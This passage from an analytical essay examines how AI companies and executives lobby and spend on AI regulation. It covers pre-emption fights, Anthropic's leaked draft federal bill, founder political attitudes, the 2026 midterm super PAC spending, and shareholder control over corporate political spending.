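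| Meta | Reportedly lobbied for the ten-year freeze | Opposed SB 1047 | Objected to liability for what others do with its open models | Unclear | Released its Llama models openly and lobbied to protect such releases |
| Google | Asked for it in 2025 | Opposed SB 1047 | Argued that developers often can't control how customers use a model | Criticised Biden-era limits as a burden on American cloud companies | Signed Nvidia's letter, a few days late |
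| Microsoft | Reportedly lobbied for the ten-year freeze | Hated SB 1047, by Amodei's account | Unclear | Wanted looser limits on data centres abroad; backed a bill putting American chip buyers ahead of Chinese ones | Defended open models in a 2024 statement with Andreessen Horowitz |
| Nvidia | Wants one federal standard | Opposes state-by-state rules | Unclear | Opposes tighter controls | Organised the July 2026 letter defending them |
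| Andreessen Horowitz | Wants it | Campaigned against SB 1047 | Wants the law to punish harmful uses of AI, not the building of models | Unclear | Strongly in favour |

Commercial interest is enough to explain both positions in Nvidia's row. Tighter export controls would cost it sales in China, and everybody who runs an open-weight model needs chips.

Microsoft's two positions on chip exports also serve its commercial interests, though they look inconsistent. Microsoft rents out computing power around the world, so limits on chips for its foreign data centres hurt it. The GAIN AI Act, which it backed in 2025, would have made chip makers offer scarce processors to American customers before Chinese ones, and Microsoft is one of the largest American customers. Andreessen Horowitz and Meta also fit this pattern. Andreessen Horowitz has invested in makers of open models such as Mistral, and Meta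 gave away its Llama models.

Commercial interest explains quick changes of position less well. Masnick (2026) describes how most of the AI industry signed Nvidia's letter against restricting open-weight models, but OpenAI, Google and Anthropic did not. Coverage focused on their absence, and within days OpenAI and Google had signed. Their businesses can't have changed much in that time. More likely, the publicity made it harder to stay off the list, which supports the third explanation. OpenAI's retreat on export controls, which Mowshowitz mentions in passing, could be similar. The administration had moved towards looser limits on sales to China, and OpenAI was working closely with the White House, but nobody at the company has publicly explained the change.

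Anthropic's position is the hardest to classify. It shares the other labs' interest in a single national rule, and Amodei argued for one in June 2025. CryptoSlate's *Anthropic CEO calls for AI transparency* reports that he opposed the ten-year freeze but expected a national disclosure standard to override state measures once Congress passed it. Anthropic's disagreement with Google and OpenAI at that point was therefore mostly over whether Congress had to pass a federal rule before overriding state laws.

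Companies disagree more about state laws. The Information's *Anthropic Splits From Google, OpenAI Over State AI Safety Bill* describes a Massachusetts proposal that would require large developers to hire independent evaluators every four months to assess catastrophic risks. A company trying to save money would have reason to oppose this rule, though one that expects to pass its evaluations might see it differently.

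The table shows what the companies asked for but not who worked on the requests, so it can't test the second explanation. Researchers could watch Anthropic, which has announced that Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, a former justice of California's supreme court, will join as chief global affairs officer. Cuéllar helped lead the expert group whose report shaped SB 53. If Martin is right, Anthropic's positions should move towards that group's views. But if the company hired Cuéllar because it already shared those views, its positions may not move at all.

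### The leaked federal bill

In mid-2026 Anthropic published a policy proposal, the Advanced AI Framework, that went beyond the transparency rules the company had previously supported. The framework called for mandatory testing and audits, and for government power to block dangerous models. The draft bill was meant to put the framework into legislative language. Politico published the text on 16 October.

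Under the draft, independent evaluators would register with the Commerce Department and check the labs' models. A lab could pay its own evaluator, provided the fee didn't depend on the result, and the evaluator would have 72 hours to report an imminent risk. The government could block a model only if it posed a foreseeable and imminent risk of harm on the scale that California's SB 53 counts as catastrophic. According to Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*, the risk would have to come from a bioweapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control.

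Commerce would have to persuade a federal court to issue the order, and the draft barred every other agency from suspending a model. The draft would also have overridden state laws on public disclosure, outside evaluation and incident reporting, but not those on child safety or civil rights.

Safety advocates compared all this with the FRONTIER Act, which was already before the House. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, made the fullest case against the draft:

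- **Evaluators.** The draft had no licensing or standards for them, so they could certify themselves. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI expected auditors to compete by offering the cheapest and least bothersome checks.
- **Blocking a model.** The court would owe no deference to Commerce or to the evaluators. It would have to consider the harm that an order would do to the developer, users and the public. Calvin pointed out that it had no matching instruction to consider the harm of leaving the model available.
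- **State powers.** The draft would have stopped state legislatures and courts from suspending a model over catastrophic risk. Calvin thought this probably made a dangerous model harder to stop than it is under existing law.
- **Updating the rules.** Commerce could never set standards for evaluators or for what counts as a safe model, so tightening the rules would take another act of Congress.

Hashim also praised parts of the draft, including its provisions on security and on AI systems that automate AI research, which were stronger than the FRONTIER Act's. Broad pre-emption wasn't unique to Anthropic, since an earlier congressional draft, the Great American AI Act, also included it. The Institute for Law & AI called that draft the best attempt at a federal framework at that point, but thought it should not pass with such broad pre-emption.

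The criticism probably did more damage because the draft conflicted with Anthropic's earlier positions. In June the company had urged Congress not to block state AI laws without a "rigorous" federal law on catastrophic risks (Sunil, 2026, *Anthropic urges US to not block state AI regulations*). When it endorsed California's SB 53 in 2025, it argued that regulators should be able to update the rules as the technology advanced, but the draft would not have let Commerce do that.

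Cimino answered the critics within days but promised less than the rewrite reported in headlines. The one firm promise was that Anthropic would revise the pre-emption text to make clear that states kept a role in setting standards for evaluators and in regulating a lab's ability to shut a model down. Cimino thought it was "probably time to re-evaluate" the damage thresholds. Cimino defended the need for a meaningful standard of proof in the court test and offered to keep talking.

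Cimino, who is in charge of the lobbying, also said why pre-emption was included at all. Some members of Congress are very reluctant to pass an AI law that doesn't limit regulation at either the state or the federal level, so a bill without pre-emption might not advance. This is the third explanation, but it also supports the second, because a federal affairs team spends its days with congressional offices and is likely to write something they could accept. A chief executive reading every word, as Amodei did with SB 1047, might have noticed that the result no longer matched the published framework.

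The Democrats won both houses of Congress in November, and Trahan, the lead Democrat on the FRONTIER Act, came out for floor pre-emption. On 30 November Amodei published an essay with five principles for legislation. *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight* (Stanton, 2026) put the essay in the context of the coming change of control. A week later Amodei wrote that federal law should mainly set a floor for state laws, not a ceiling. The criticism, the election and Trahan's move came within about six weeks, so it is impossible to tell which mattered most. Amodei said that the team had drafted the pre-emption clause too broadly and that the company's view had not changed.

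The promised revision may never appear. In the same post, Amodei was unsure whether Anthropic would write any more legislative language, and suggested that a looser framework that members of Congress could draw on for their own bills might work better. A framework would avoid another draft that looks like a finished bill, but it would also make the company's lobbying harder to check. Amodei maintains that Anthropic asks for the same things in private as in public, but outsiders learned that the draft went further on pre-emption only because somebody leaked it.

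### The charge of regulatory capture

Regulatory capture is when an industry shapes its own regulation to suit itself at the public's expense. Wei, Ezell and colleagues (2024), in *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?*, asked 17 AI policy experts how this might happen in the United States. The experts worried mainly that companies would bring about weak rules, no rules, or rules that served some goals and neglected others. Fifteen of the 17 mentioned agenda-setting, where companies influence which problems and solutions officials consider. Thirteen mentioned direct advocacy, and ten mentioned influence over academic research. The interviews took place before the current lobbying boom, and they gathered the impressions of a small group without measuring how much influence companies had. Still, a lab that gives congressional offices a model bill is engaged in both agenda-setting and direct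 advocacy, the two activities the experts mentioned most.

Anthropic's critics make two charges of capture that seem to contradict each other. The first is that it wants rules that are too strict. In October 2025 David Sacks, then President Trump's AI adviser, accused it of a "sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". According to EconoTimes, Sacks has also argued that safeguards for advanced systems could weigh more heavily on smaller companies and independent developers. Masnick makes a similar complaint about open-weight models, which Anthropic has never released, arguing that the restrictions it favours would take away most of what makes them useful.

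In an interview for KQED's *SF’s Anthropic Backs California AI Safety Bill After Newsom Vetoed 1st Attempt*, Amodei described the disclosures that SB 53 requires as "something that Anthropic actually already does". A law that requires what a company already does costs that company little and may cost its rivals more.

But SB 53 would do little to hurt start-ups. As Amodei pointed out in reply to Sacks, its heaviest duty, publishing a safety framework, applies only to the largest developers. The rivals that would have to change their practices are companies such as Meta and Google, which can easily afford to. Anthropic may have gained a little from the law, but supporting it also annoyed an administration that could harm the company far more than the law helped it. Amodei believes this support is part of the reason some government departments have been hostile to Anthropic.

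Safety advocates make the second charge, that Anthropic wants rules that are too weak. Hashim thought the leaked draft read like business interests beating safety concerns. Mowshowitz argued that Anthropic feared the government enforcing rules against it more than it feared a government unable to enforce rules on anyone. Both charges could be true. A large lab might well like rules that make everybody publish safety documents, as it already does, but make it hard for the government to stop the lab's next release.

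The Commerce Department's export controls in June had given Anthropic a recent reason to worry about the government's power to block models. Amodei defends the court test by arguing that an agency with unlimited power to block models never has to develop a rigorous process and may end up approving things too easily. He thinks having to justify its decisions to a judge would make the agency more careful. This is a reasonable argument about how agencies behave, but it doesn't address Calvin's point that, under the draft, the court would weigh only one side's harms. Mowshowitz would let the government take a model down first and argue in court afterwards, since some mistakes with advanced AI could not be undone.

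Amodei's broader reply is that Anthropic has made many choices that cost it money. Answering Calvin in October, Amodei listed Anthropic's support for SB 53 and for export controls, its strict filters on biology questions, the delayed release of its Mythos model, its clash with the Pentagon and its refusal to sell to Chinese-owned companies. Mowshowitz accepted that these were costly, but thought other considerations had compelled Anthropic to act as it did in several cases.

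Most of the list concerns how Anthropic runs its business, which is weak evidence about what it asks of government. Anthropic supports export controls, but they also hold back its Chinese competitors. Its support for SB 53 is better evidence because it carried political risk. The Massachusetts bill may be better still, since it would require frequent outside evaluations that Anthropic's main rivals don't want.

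Amodei concedes that Anthropic is not free of bias, but asks critics not to attribute every disagreement to corporate interest, because the company knows from experience how a rule would work when a lab is training and releasing models. Officials need that knowledge and have few other sources for it. This dependence is also why the experts interviewed by Wei and colleagues worried about companies setting the agenda.

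In December, Amodei promised to support five measures, including a compulsory waiting period to slow recursive self-improvement, the process in which AI systems do much of the work of building their successors. His support for the waiting period would be hard to explain as self-interest. Claude already leads 26% of Anthropic's AI development tasks, according to Calvin's list, so the wait would probably slow Anthropic more than most of its competitors. In October, Cimino said the company was still working out whether and how ideas like this could become policy language.

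## Do executives' own beliefs shape what the industry asks for?

Amodei's account of SB 1047 describes a chief executive who reread the bill for weeks and then largely made up his own mind. If other companies work that way, their positions may depend a good deal on what their leaders believe about government, as well as on what would earn the company money. Belief and interest are hard to tell apart, because executives tend to hold beliefs that are good for business.

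### What technology founders think of government

*Predispositions and the Political Behavior of American Economic Elites* (Broockman, Ferenstein and Malhotra, 2018) is the most careful attempt to separate the two. The researchers surveyed technology founders in late February 2017, well before the AI boom. They drew names at random from people listed as founders or chief executives on Crunchbase, a database of technology companies. After trial surveys, they registered their predictions and then contacted 4,245 new people, of whom 691 (16%) replied. They excluded 88 who were neither US citizens nor residents, leaving 603. The typical respondent was a millionaire running a company with roughly 100 employees.

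The same week, the researchers put the same questions to two other groups:

- 1,152 campaign donors, mostly millionaires, with the top 1% of givers deliberately over-represented.
- 1,636 members of the public, of whom 4.4%, or about 70 people, said they were millionaires.

The founders were mostly Democrats. About 75% had supported Hillary Clinton in 2016 and 9% Donald Trump. They also favoured redistribution, with 83% backing higher taxes on people earning over $1 million a year and 82% supporting universal health care even if it meant higher taxes. "Libertarian" is a poor description of them, since fewer than a quarter said they would like to live in a society whose government provided only defence and policing, compared with 68% of Republican donors.

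They resembled Republican donors on regulation. About 82% thought the government should make it easier to fire workers, and 70% opposed regulating Uber as strictly as taxis. Most (74%) wanted labour unions to lose influence, compared with 18% of Democratic donors.

The researchers also asked everyone to choose among four combinations of regulation and redistribution. Redistribution here means taxing the wealthy to pay for social programmes.

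| Group | Regulate tightly and redistribute | Regulate lightly and redistribute | Regulate tightly, don't redistribute | Regulate lightly, don't redistribute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Technology founders | 17.9% | 60.1% | 2.8% | 19.3% |
| Democratic donors | 62.6% | 34.7% | 1.2% | 1.5% |
| Republican donors | 2.8% | 20.9% | 1.6% | 74.7% |
| Democrats in the public | 53.8% | 36.3% | 6.0% | 3.9% |
| Republicans in the public | 28.8% | 34.5% | 9.3% | 27.4% |
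| Millionaires in the public | 31.8% | 30.3% | 9.1% | 28.8% |

The founders' wealth doesn't explain their answers, since other millionaires were spread fairly evenly across three of the four options. Age, education, gender and where the founders live don't explain them either, because the differences remained after the researchers controlled for these factors.

### Values or self-interest?

Broockman and colleagues ran an experiment to test whether founders oppose regulation simply to protect their own industry. They randomly split each group in two. One half judged whether Uber's "surge pricing", which raises fares when demand is high, was fair. The other half judged whether it was fair for florists to raise prices on a holiday. If founders were only defending a fellow technology company, they should have been less supportive of the florists.

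Among founders, 93% thought Uber's pricing was fair and 96% thought florists' pricing was. In the general public, 61% of Democrats and 58% of Republicans called the florists' pricing unfair. The founders seem to sincerely believe that sellers should be free to charge what the market will bear.

Among founders, 76% wanted private-sector unions to have less influence and 72% wanted the same for unions of government workers, although few founders would ever bargain with the latter. Founders were also more opposed than Democrats to regulating each of the six industries they were asked about: banks, health insurers, oil companies, drones, self-driving cars and internet data. The gap was about 0.08 on a scale from 0 to 1 for the non-technology industries and hardly larger for the technology ones.

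In March 2018 the researchers surveyed computer science and biology students at Stanford to see whether people held the same views before starting a company. Stanford produces more technology founders than any other American university. Among the computer scientists, 57% chose light regulation with redistribution, nearly the same share as among the founders, compared with 39% of the biologists. So people who already hold these views may be drawn to the industry.

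These tests are good evidence against the idea that founders only look after technology companies, but weaker evidence against a broader kind of self-interest. Founders are also employers and sellers, and all sellers gain from a general rule that they may set their own prices. The florist question isn't about technology, but it is still about a business owner. Founders also differed most from Democrats on issues that matter most to employers, such as firing workers. On unions, the computer science students looked like other Democrats, which suggests that some of the founders' hostility to unions came from running a company.

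Another experiment's results are more mixed than the researchers' summary suggests. They asked people whether government regulation of business "does more harm than good", with some versions of the question naming technology, banks or drug companies instead of business in general. On the general version, founders and ordinary Democrats gave almost the same answers, averaging 2.61 and 2.58 on a four-point scale. Both groups were more critical of regulation when the question named technology, by similar amounts, which the researchers take as evidence against self-interest. But the founders were also much less critical of regulation when the question named banks. Their scores for technology and banking differed by 0.78 points, twice the gap among ordinary Democrats. The gap among Democratic donors was as large as the founders', so it may only mean that people who follow politics closely draw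 sharper distinctions between industries.

The researchers acknowledge that their surveys can't establish what causes founders' views, and that students may be answering with their future earnings in mind. They also don't settle what happens when an executive's values conflict with the industry's interests, which is the case that matters most for this question.

These results may not apply to AI, because the founders mostly ran start-ups and none of the questions was about catastrophic risk. Someone who thinks taxi rules are pointless might still want outside audits of a model that could help someone make a bioweapon. Leaders of frontier labs have also been unusual in warning about their own technology. In May 2023 Sam Altman, Dario Amodei and Demis Hassabis, who leads Google DeepMind, signed a one-sentence statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war.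 Yet a year later their companies split over SB 1047, despite their leaders' shared belief about the danger.

### What executives do with their own money

Executives' survey answers may not reflect their real views, so researchers also look at their campaign donations. Adam Bonica's *Avenues of Influence* (2016) matched directors and executives of Fortune 500 companies with federal records of campaign donations. Their politics varied widely, even within one company, and their giving followed ideology more closely than that of corporate PACs, which tend to support incumbents. If executives at the same firm disagree, the firm's position can't reflect all of their beliefs, so some views must prevail over others.

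Chief executives lean Republican as a group. In *The Politics of CEOs*, Cohen, Hazan and colleagues (2019) examined the political donations of more than 3,800 people who led S&P 1500 companies between 2000 and 2017. More than half gave mainly to Republicans and about a fifth mainly to Democrats. Companies with Republican chief executives also tended to tell investors less about their political spending. The study doesn't show that the chief executives caused this, since a board that dislikes disclosure may also prefer to hire a chief executive who shares its politics.

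Executives' personal donations don't always reflect their own beliefs, though. *Campaign Contributions over CEOs' Careers* (Fremeth, Richter and Schaufele, 2013) followed people who led S&P 500 companies and found that their own giving more than doubled when they became chief executive. Their interest in politics probably didn't grow that much, so some of the money comes with the job, either because candidates start asking or because the executive is now buying goodwill for the company.

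For years, technology was an exception to the Republican lean. Broockman and colleagues reproduce figures by Bonica and Howard Rosenthal showing that the technology billionaires among the 400 richest Americans increasingly gave to Democrats. Some of the most prominent have since switched. Marc Andreessen, co-founder of Andreessen Horowitz, supported Clinton in 2016 and Trump in 2024, citing the Biden administration's approach to crypto and AI and a proposed tax on unrealised investment gains. His objections to regulation fit the 2017 survey's findings, but his objection to the tax doesn't, since most founders surveyed were happy to tax the rich.

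### Two networks of donors

The 2026 midterms were the first American elections in which AI executives and companies spent heavily on the issue of AI regulation. Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry's Influence Operation* (2026) puts gifts by AI companies, executives and investors at over $180 million. This total is of limited use for working out what any donor wanted, because it combines personal and corporate money and includes donors on opposite sides.

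Leading the Future, which launched in August 2025, is the larger of two networks. It has one super PAC for Democrats, Think Big, and one for Republicans, American Mission. Its advocacy group, Build American AI, campaigns on policy and does not disclose its donors. Public First, set up as a rival, has an advocacy group that also does not disclose its donors, Public First Action, and three super PACs, one for each party and one that works with both.

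The largest gifts that outsiders know about are these:

| Donor | Recipient | Amount | Whose money |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, and Anna Brockman | Leading the Future | $25 million | Personal |
| Marc Andreessen | Leading the Future | $25 million | Personal, though some reports credit the firm |
| Ben Horowitz, co-founder of Andreessen Horowitz | Leading the Future | $25 million | Personal, though some reports credit the firm |
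| Anthropic | Public First Action | $40 million, in two gifts | Company |
| Dario Amodei | Public First's super PAC | $1 million | Personal |

Leading the Future's other donors include Joe Lonsdale, a co-founder of the data company Palantir, the investor Ron Conway and the AI search company Perplexity, according to CNBC's *What AI companies want for the millions they're spending on elections* (2026). Axios' *Pro-AI super PAC keeps $31M ready for the midterms* reports that Public First's main super PAC raised about $3.4 million between April and June, much of it from Anthropic's executives and employees.

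The networks report raising more than the identifiable gifts add up to. Leading the Future announced in April that it and its affiliates had raised more than $140 million, according to Axios' *AI influence network takes shape as cash piles up* (2026). Two months later, Michigan Public's *An AI proxy war could reshape Congress* (2026) reported just over $75 million for Leading the Future alone. The affiliates account for some of the difference, and promised money that never arrived may account for more. The group had said the Brockmans would give $50 million, but they gave only half.

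Public First Action said it had raised more than $80 million by the end of June, including $20 million in ten days (Axios' *AI safeguards group Public First Action says it has raised $80 million* (2026)). Outsiders can't check that total or tell how much of it came from people who work in AI. Brad Carson, who runs the group, told CNBC that employees of OpenAI, Google, DeepMind and X were among the donors.

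### What the donors wanted

The networks are further apart on candidates than on policy. Leading the Future wants light regulation and federal pre-emption, which it and Build American AI spent $10 million campaigning for in 2025. Public First wants stronger safeguards and has fought attempts to override state laws without replacing them. But Carson accepts that pre-emption would be natural if Congress passed a "comprehensive federal approach". Both groups want rules to protect children online.

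New York's RAISE Act shows how small the remaining difference can be. Leading the Future opposed the original bill but supported the law after Governor Hochul got legislators to weaken its reporting duties and penalties, which brought it closer to California's law. The group still spent heavily against one of the law's authors.

Voters would have learned little about any of this from the advertising. Before the Texas primary in March, American Mission spent about $372,000 on an ad for Chris Gober, a Republican candidate for Congress. The Texas Tribune (2026) reported that the ad called Gober a "Trump conservative" and a "MAGA warrior", and that its closest reference to AI was his support for technology investment to "defeat China". Gober won the nomination. The spending makes more sense as an attempt to have friends in Congress than as an attempt to persuade the public that state AI laws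 were a mistake. It copies the approach of Fairshake, the crypto industry's super PAC, which spent heavily in 2024 to help allies in both parties and punish opponents.

This makes the ads poor evidence of what the donors believe, and the choice of candidates is only slightly better evidence. Donors may give to the same super PAC because they think AI will cure diseases and regulation will delay the cures, because they own shares in AI companies, or for both reasons.

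### The New York primary

The networks spent the most on the race of Alex Bores, a New York State Assembly member who co-wrote the RAISE Act and ran for Congress in Manhattan. Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million against him in the June Democratic primary, and Public First spent about $15 million supporting him, according to Stan (2026), in *AI super PACs' biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*. Sledge (2026), in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms*, counted a slightly smaller total of $21.3 million from federal records. By either count, the race took about two-fifths of the $50.7 million that the two networks spent on primaries.

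Bores came second to Micah Lasher, but this wasn't clearly a win for the executives who want light regulation, because Public First outspent them by nearly two to one and Lasher had also campaigned on AI safety. Leading the Future didn't celebrate the result in public. Axios' *AI money finds resistance on the campaign trail* (2026) reported that Nathan Calvin of Encode took this as a sign that the group knew it wasn't responsible for Bores's loss, though Encode supports the kind of law that Bores wrote and has reason to prefer that explanation.

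Leading the Future's leaders had accepted the law that Bores helped to pass, so their spending in the race could not have been an attempt to stop it. CNBC attributes the spending largely to his having wanted a tougher version. If that is right, the race shows that they wanted to deter other legislators from pushing for similarly tough laws.

### The November results

After the primary, the networks became much more cautious. In late October, Sledge found that only 5% of their direct spending on races had gone to contested seats in the general election. Leading the Future spent about $10 million on the general election, mostly in seats already safe for the candidates it backed.

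Its largest spending on a competitive race was the $4.8 million that two of its super PACs spent supporting the Republican Darline Graham in South Carolina's Senate race. She lost to the Democrat Annie Andrews, who had nicknamed her "Data Center Darline". In the closest races, most Republicans supported by either network lost. Chow (2026), in *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms*, attributes some of the Democrats' gains to anger over data centres.

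AI super PACs spent $79 million across 68 House and Senate seats, according to Tech Influence Watch, a tracker run by the writer Molly White. That is the best available total for AI alone. The larger figure in White's *Crypto and AI's $250 million election goes sideways* (2026) includes crypto industry spending. The side backed by the AI and crypto super PACs lost nine of the twelve competitive races called by the morning after the election.

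Leading the Future finished with just over $20 million unspent. Altman had already concluded in October that AI money in politics was clearly not working.

In the first half of the year, the networks' records had looked much better. By July, 25 of the 28 candidates Leading the Future supported had won their primaries, and only one had lost. But donors who choose likely winners will have a good record whether or not their money makes a difference, and November's results suggest that this explains much of the earlier success.

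### Was it OpenAI's money?

The distinction between an executive's political donations and the company's matters because only the company's are made with its owners' money and in its name. OpenAI made this distinction publicly on 1 June 2026 in *Our views on AI policy and political advocacy*, which stated that the company had made no donations to super PACs, candidates or campaigns and had no employee-funded PAC. It said that the Brockmans had supported Leading the Future in a personal capacity, that OpenAI did not direct the group or have "visibility into their operations", and that no outside political group spoke for the company.

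Transformer's *OpenAI isn't being consistently candid about Leading the Future* complicates this account. On 3 May Nathan Leamer, executive director of Build American AI, texted the publication that he had four funders and that "OpenAI is just one of them". Leamer later wrote that the "corporate funders all have a say", but that they dealt with Zac Moffat and Josh Vlasto, who run Leading the Future.

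Leading the Future and OpenAI both denied it. A spokesperson for Leading the Future told Transformer that neither the group nor its affiliates had ever received money from OpenAI, and that Moffat and Vlasto alone made the decisions. OpenAI's spokesperson said that neither the company nor the Brockmans had donated to Build American AI or been involved with it.

These statements may conflict less than they seem to. By Leamer's account, Leading the Future funds Build American AI, and the Brockmans funded Leading the Future. If Leamer was using "OpenAI" as shorthand for its president, every denial could be literally true. Even then, someone running the campaign thought of Brockman's money as OpenAI's, and people in Congress may have too. If OpenAI did fund the group directly, its statement was false, but Leamer's messages are the only evidence for that, and nobody has produced a record of a payment.

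Chris Lehane, OpenAI's head of global affairs, is a firmer link between OpenAI and Leading the Future than the disputed money. OpenAI confirms that he advised on setting up the group but says he has no current involvement. Transformer also reported that people in AI policy circles believed Lehane had picked Vlasto to help lead it, and neither organisation denied this when asked. So the executive in charge of OpenAI's policy work helped to set up a group that campaigned for federal pre-emption, in the same year that OpenAI asked the White House for it. The June statement didn't mention his role.

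The company and the group also changed direction at about the same time. In the spring of 2026, with some of its staff objecting, OpenAI dropped its support for the Illinois liability bill and endorsed the stricter SB 315. Build American AI endorsed SB 315 soon afterwards, once the legislature had passed it, and Leading the Future endorsed the RAISE Act. OpenAI's change may have influenced them, but a group gives up very little by endorsing a bill that has already passed, and one about to spend millions on elections had its own reasons to sound less hostile to regulation.

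Andreessen Horowitz didn't make the same move. The American Innovators Network, another group it backs, opposed both laws. Leading the Future's two main funders therefore wanted different things. The group's message shifted towards the laws OpenAI supported, but it kept spending on candidates who opposed strict rules. That is hard to explain if a donor's beliefs alone determine what such a group asks for.

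### Why Brockman gave, and why he stopped

Brockman has attributed the gifts to his beliefs about AI. In an interview with WIRED in February 2026, quoted by Gizmodo, he called AI the most impactful technology humanity will ever have created and added, "Getting that right and making that benefit everyone, that's the most important thing." He presented himself as an apolitical founder who wanted government to support AI as the public was turning against it. The Brockmans had also given $25 million to MAGA Inc., a super PAC that supports President Trump.

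Brockman may well be sincere, but his statement doesn't help separate belief from interest, because he co-founded one of the companies that would benefit most from government support for AI. An executive who cared only about good relations with the White House would also have had reason to make the gift to MAGA Inc.

Brockman's backing out of the second $25 million is more informative, because keeping the promise would have harmed OpenAI. The money was due by the end of March. In June he told staff in a Slack message that he had no plans to give more, and that he felt "terrible" that the super PAC kept "reflecting on the company". The New York Times obtained the message, and *Greg Brockman backs out of a second $25m donation* (Stan, 2026) summarises its report. Brockman had also said in May that he disagreed with some of the group's spending decisions.

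Brockman was legally free to spend his own money as he liked, but his spending turned out to depend on how it affected OpenAI. He may have lost faith in the group, or his beliefs may have stayed the same while the drawbacks of acting on them grew. The message supports the second reading more, since it mentions the distraction at OpenAI but no change of mind about regulation.

### Anthropic's company money

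In the reverse of OpenAI's pattern, Anthropic gave $40 million and its chief executive gave comparatively little, which makes it much easier to attribute the politics to the company. When it announced the first $20 million in February, Anthropic (2026) cited the risks of misuse and of models acting outside their users' control. Michigan Public quotes the company as saying it did not want to "sit on the sidelines" while others spent vast sums.

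Whether this counts as election money is less clear. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Pledges $20 Million to Candidates Who Favor AI Safety* (2026) described the first gift as money for a group that backed congressional candidates. When Anthropic announced the second gift in July, it wrote that both were only for public education and policy work and "cannot be used to influence the election of any candidate".

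The restriction has limited practical effect if the recipient has other donors. Public First Action can spend Anthropic's money on research and issue advertising, and other donors' money on elections. Axios found that between April and June it passed nearly $10 million to the super PAC supporting Bores. It had raised enough from other donors to cover that, so the transfer doesn't show that it broke the condition, but Anthropic's gift may have made the transfer easier to afford. A reader who discounts OpenAI's claim that Brockman's money has nothing to do with the company should be equally wary of Anthropic's restriction.

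The two labs sell similar products to similar customers, and both would find a single national rule convenient. It would be hard to predict from commercial interest alone that one lab's president would fund the campaign against Bores and the other lab would fund the group supporting him. Broockman and colleagues' theory doesn't easily explain this either, because it predicts that people in an industry share an outlook, and the leaders of these labs don't share one on AI.

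Anthropic's leaders believed in AI regulation before they had a commercial reason to support it. Amodei and several of the company's other founders left OpenAI in 2020 and 2021 over differences about how to develop AI safely, before either company had much of a business to protect. Anthropic has since built a reputation for caution that helps it sell models and recruit researchers, so by the time it donated to Public First Action, its leaders also had a commercial interest in supporting regulation.

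## What do shareholders want, and what say do they have?

Anthropic's $40 million for Public First Action came from company funds, so its investors ultimately paid for it. No law required Anthropic to ask them first. The same is true of Meta's lobbying budget, although Meta is publicly traded and millions of people own shares in it through their pensions.

### Who has the authority to decide

Under American company law, the board of directors runs the business and leaves most decisions to executives, and political decisions are treated no differently. Bebchuk and Jackson (2010), in *Corporate Political Speech*, point out that executives can therefore spend on politics without a shareholder vote, a review by independent directors or a detailed report to shareholders. A shareholder who objects can sue, but courts rarely overrule a business decision that directors made in good faith.

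They wrote just after *Citizens United*, the 2010 Supreme Court ruling that let companies spend unlimited amounts on elections if they act independently of candidates. They argue that executives' interests are more likely to diverge from the owners' in political decisions than in ordinary ones. Political speech can also matter to shareholders for reasons other than money. An investor may not care which firm supplies the office furniture but may well object if the company helps elect somebody they oppose.

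They propose four rules for public companies:

- Shareholders would have a say in how much the company spends on politics and on whom.
- Independent directors would oversee political decisions.
- Shareholders could tighten or relax either of those rules at their own company.
- The company would have to disclose the amounts and recipients, including money that passes through intermediaries.

Bebchuk and Jackson also consider protecting a large minority of shareholders from paying for speech that the majority supports. They don't think any of these rules would limit corporate speech, since the rules would only determine whether the company actually wants to speak.

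These rules would give owners some control over gifts like Anthropic's, but less over the policies a company asks for, because changing a position costs almost nothing. Amodei's letter to Governor Newsom about SB 1047 and OpenAI's endorsement of the Illinois audit law, for example, would hardly have shown up in a political budget.

### The case against asking shareholders

Copland (2013), in *Against an SEC-Mandated Rule on Political Spending Disclosure* (Harvard Business Law Review), replied to a later article in which Bebchuk and Jackson asked the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates the stock market, to make companies disclose political spending. Copland works at the Manhattan Institute, a free-market think tank.

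Copland's simplest objection is that the sums are too small for investors to care about. Eight of the most politically active trade groups together spent about $260 million a year, or 0.0028% of the revenue of the 200 largest American companies. AI lobbying looks similarly small. Meta spent $19 million on federal lobbying in the first nine months of 2026, less than 0.01% of its 2025 revenue of $201 billion (Meta, 2026).

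Copland also thinks companies work because their owners share one goal, to make their shares worth more. Owners disagree about politics, so asking them to decide political questions would bring in disputes that companies are badly suited to settle.

Copland's third worry is that disclosure would discourage useful speech. In 2010 the retailer Target gave $150,000 to a group that backed a candidate for governor of Minnesota who opposed same-sex marriage, and activists organised a boycott. At least 16 consumer businesses left the American Legislative Exchange Council, which drafts model state laws, after a similar campaign in 2012. Copland argues that shareholders would lose if companies left trade associations for fear of boycotts, because each company would be tempted to let its competitors pay for lobbying that helps them all.

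Between 2006 and 2012, shareholders put 160 proposals for disclosure to the 250 largest companies, and none won a majority when the board opposed it. Average support was 22% in 2012, down from 26% the year before. Union pension funds sponsored 53% of the proposals with a known sponsor, and religious or socially minded investors sponsored 38%.

The votes are good evidence that most investors didn't want disclosure badly enough to oppose management, but weaker evidence that the proposals achieved nothing. *Active Firms and Active Shareholders*, a study of S&P 500 companies from 1997 to 2014, cites a count by the Center for Political Accountability, which promotes disclosure. Of 300 large companies, 160 had received proposals on political spending by 2014, and 99 of those had agreed to disclose it. Copland knew that managers often settle, but saw this as activists extracting concessions that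 other owners hadn't asked for.

*Active Firms and Active Shareholders* gives some support to that suspicion. Among companies with similar records on labour and social responsibility, those that gave more to Republicans received more proposals on social issues, mostly from funds whose own giving leaned Democratic. Some of these investors seem to have been using proposals to pursue political disagreements with the companies. Bebchuk and Jackson could fairly answer that managers had brought politics into the companies first.

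### Does political spending pay?

Shareholders would have less reason to want a say in political spending if it reliably made their companies more valuable. *Corporate Political Donations* (Aggarwal, Meschke and Wang, 2012) compares two explanations for donations. They might be an investment that brings contracts or more favorable rules, or they might be an agency problem, in which managers use shareholders' money to buy themselves a perk.

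The study covered donations from company funds between 1991 and 2004, mainly "soft money", the unlimited gifts to political parties that Congress banned in 2002. Only 1,381 companies, about 11% of those publicly traded, made any such donations. It then compared each company's share returns over the following year with what a standard model of the stock market predicted.

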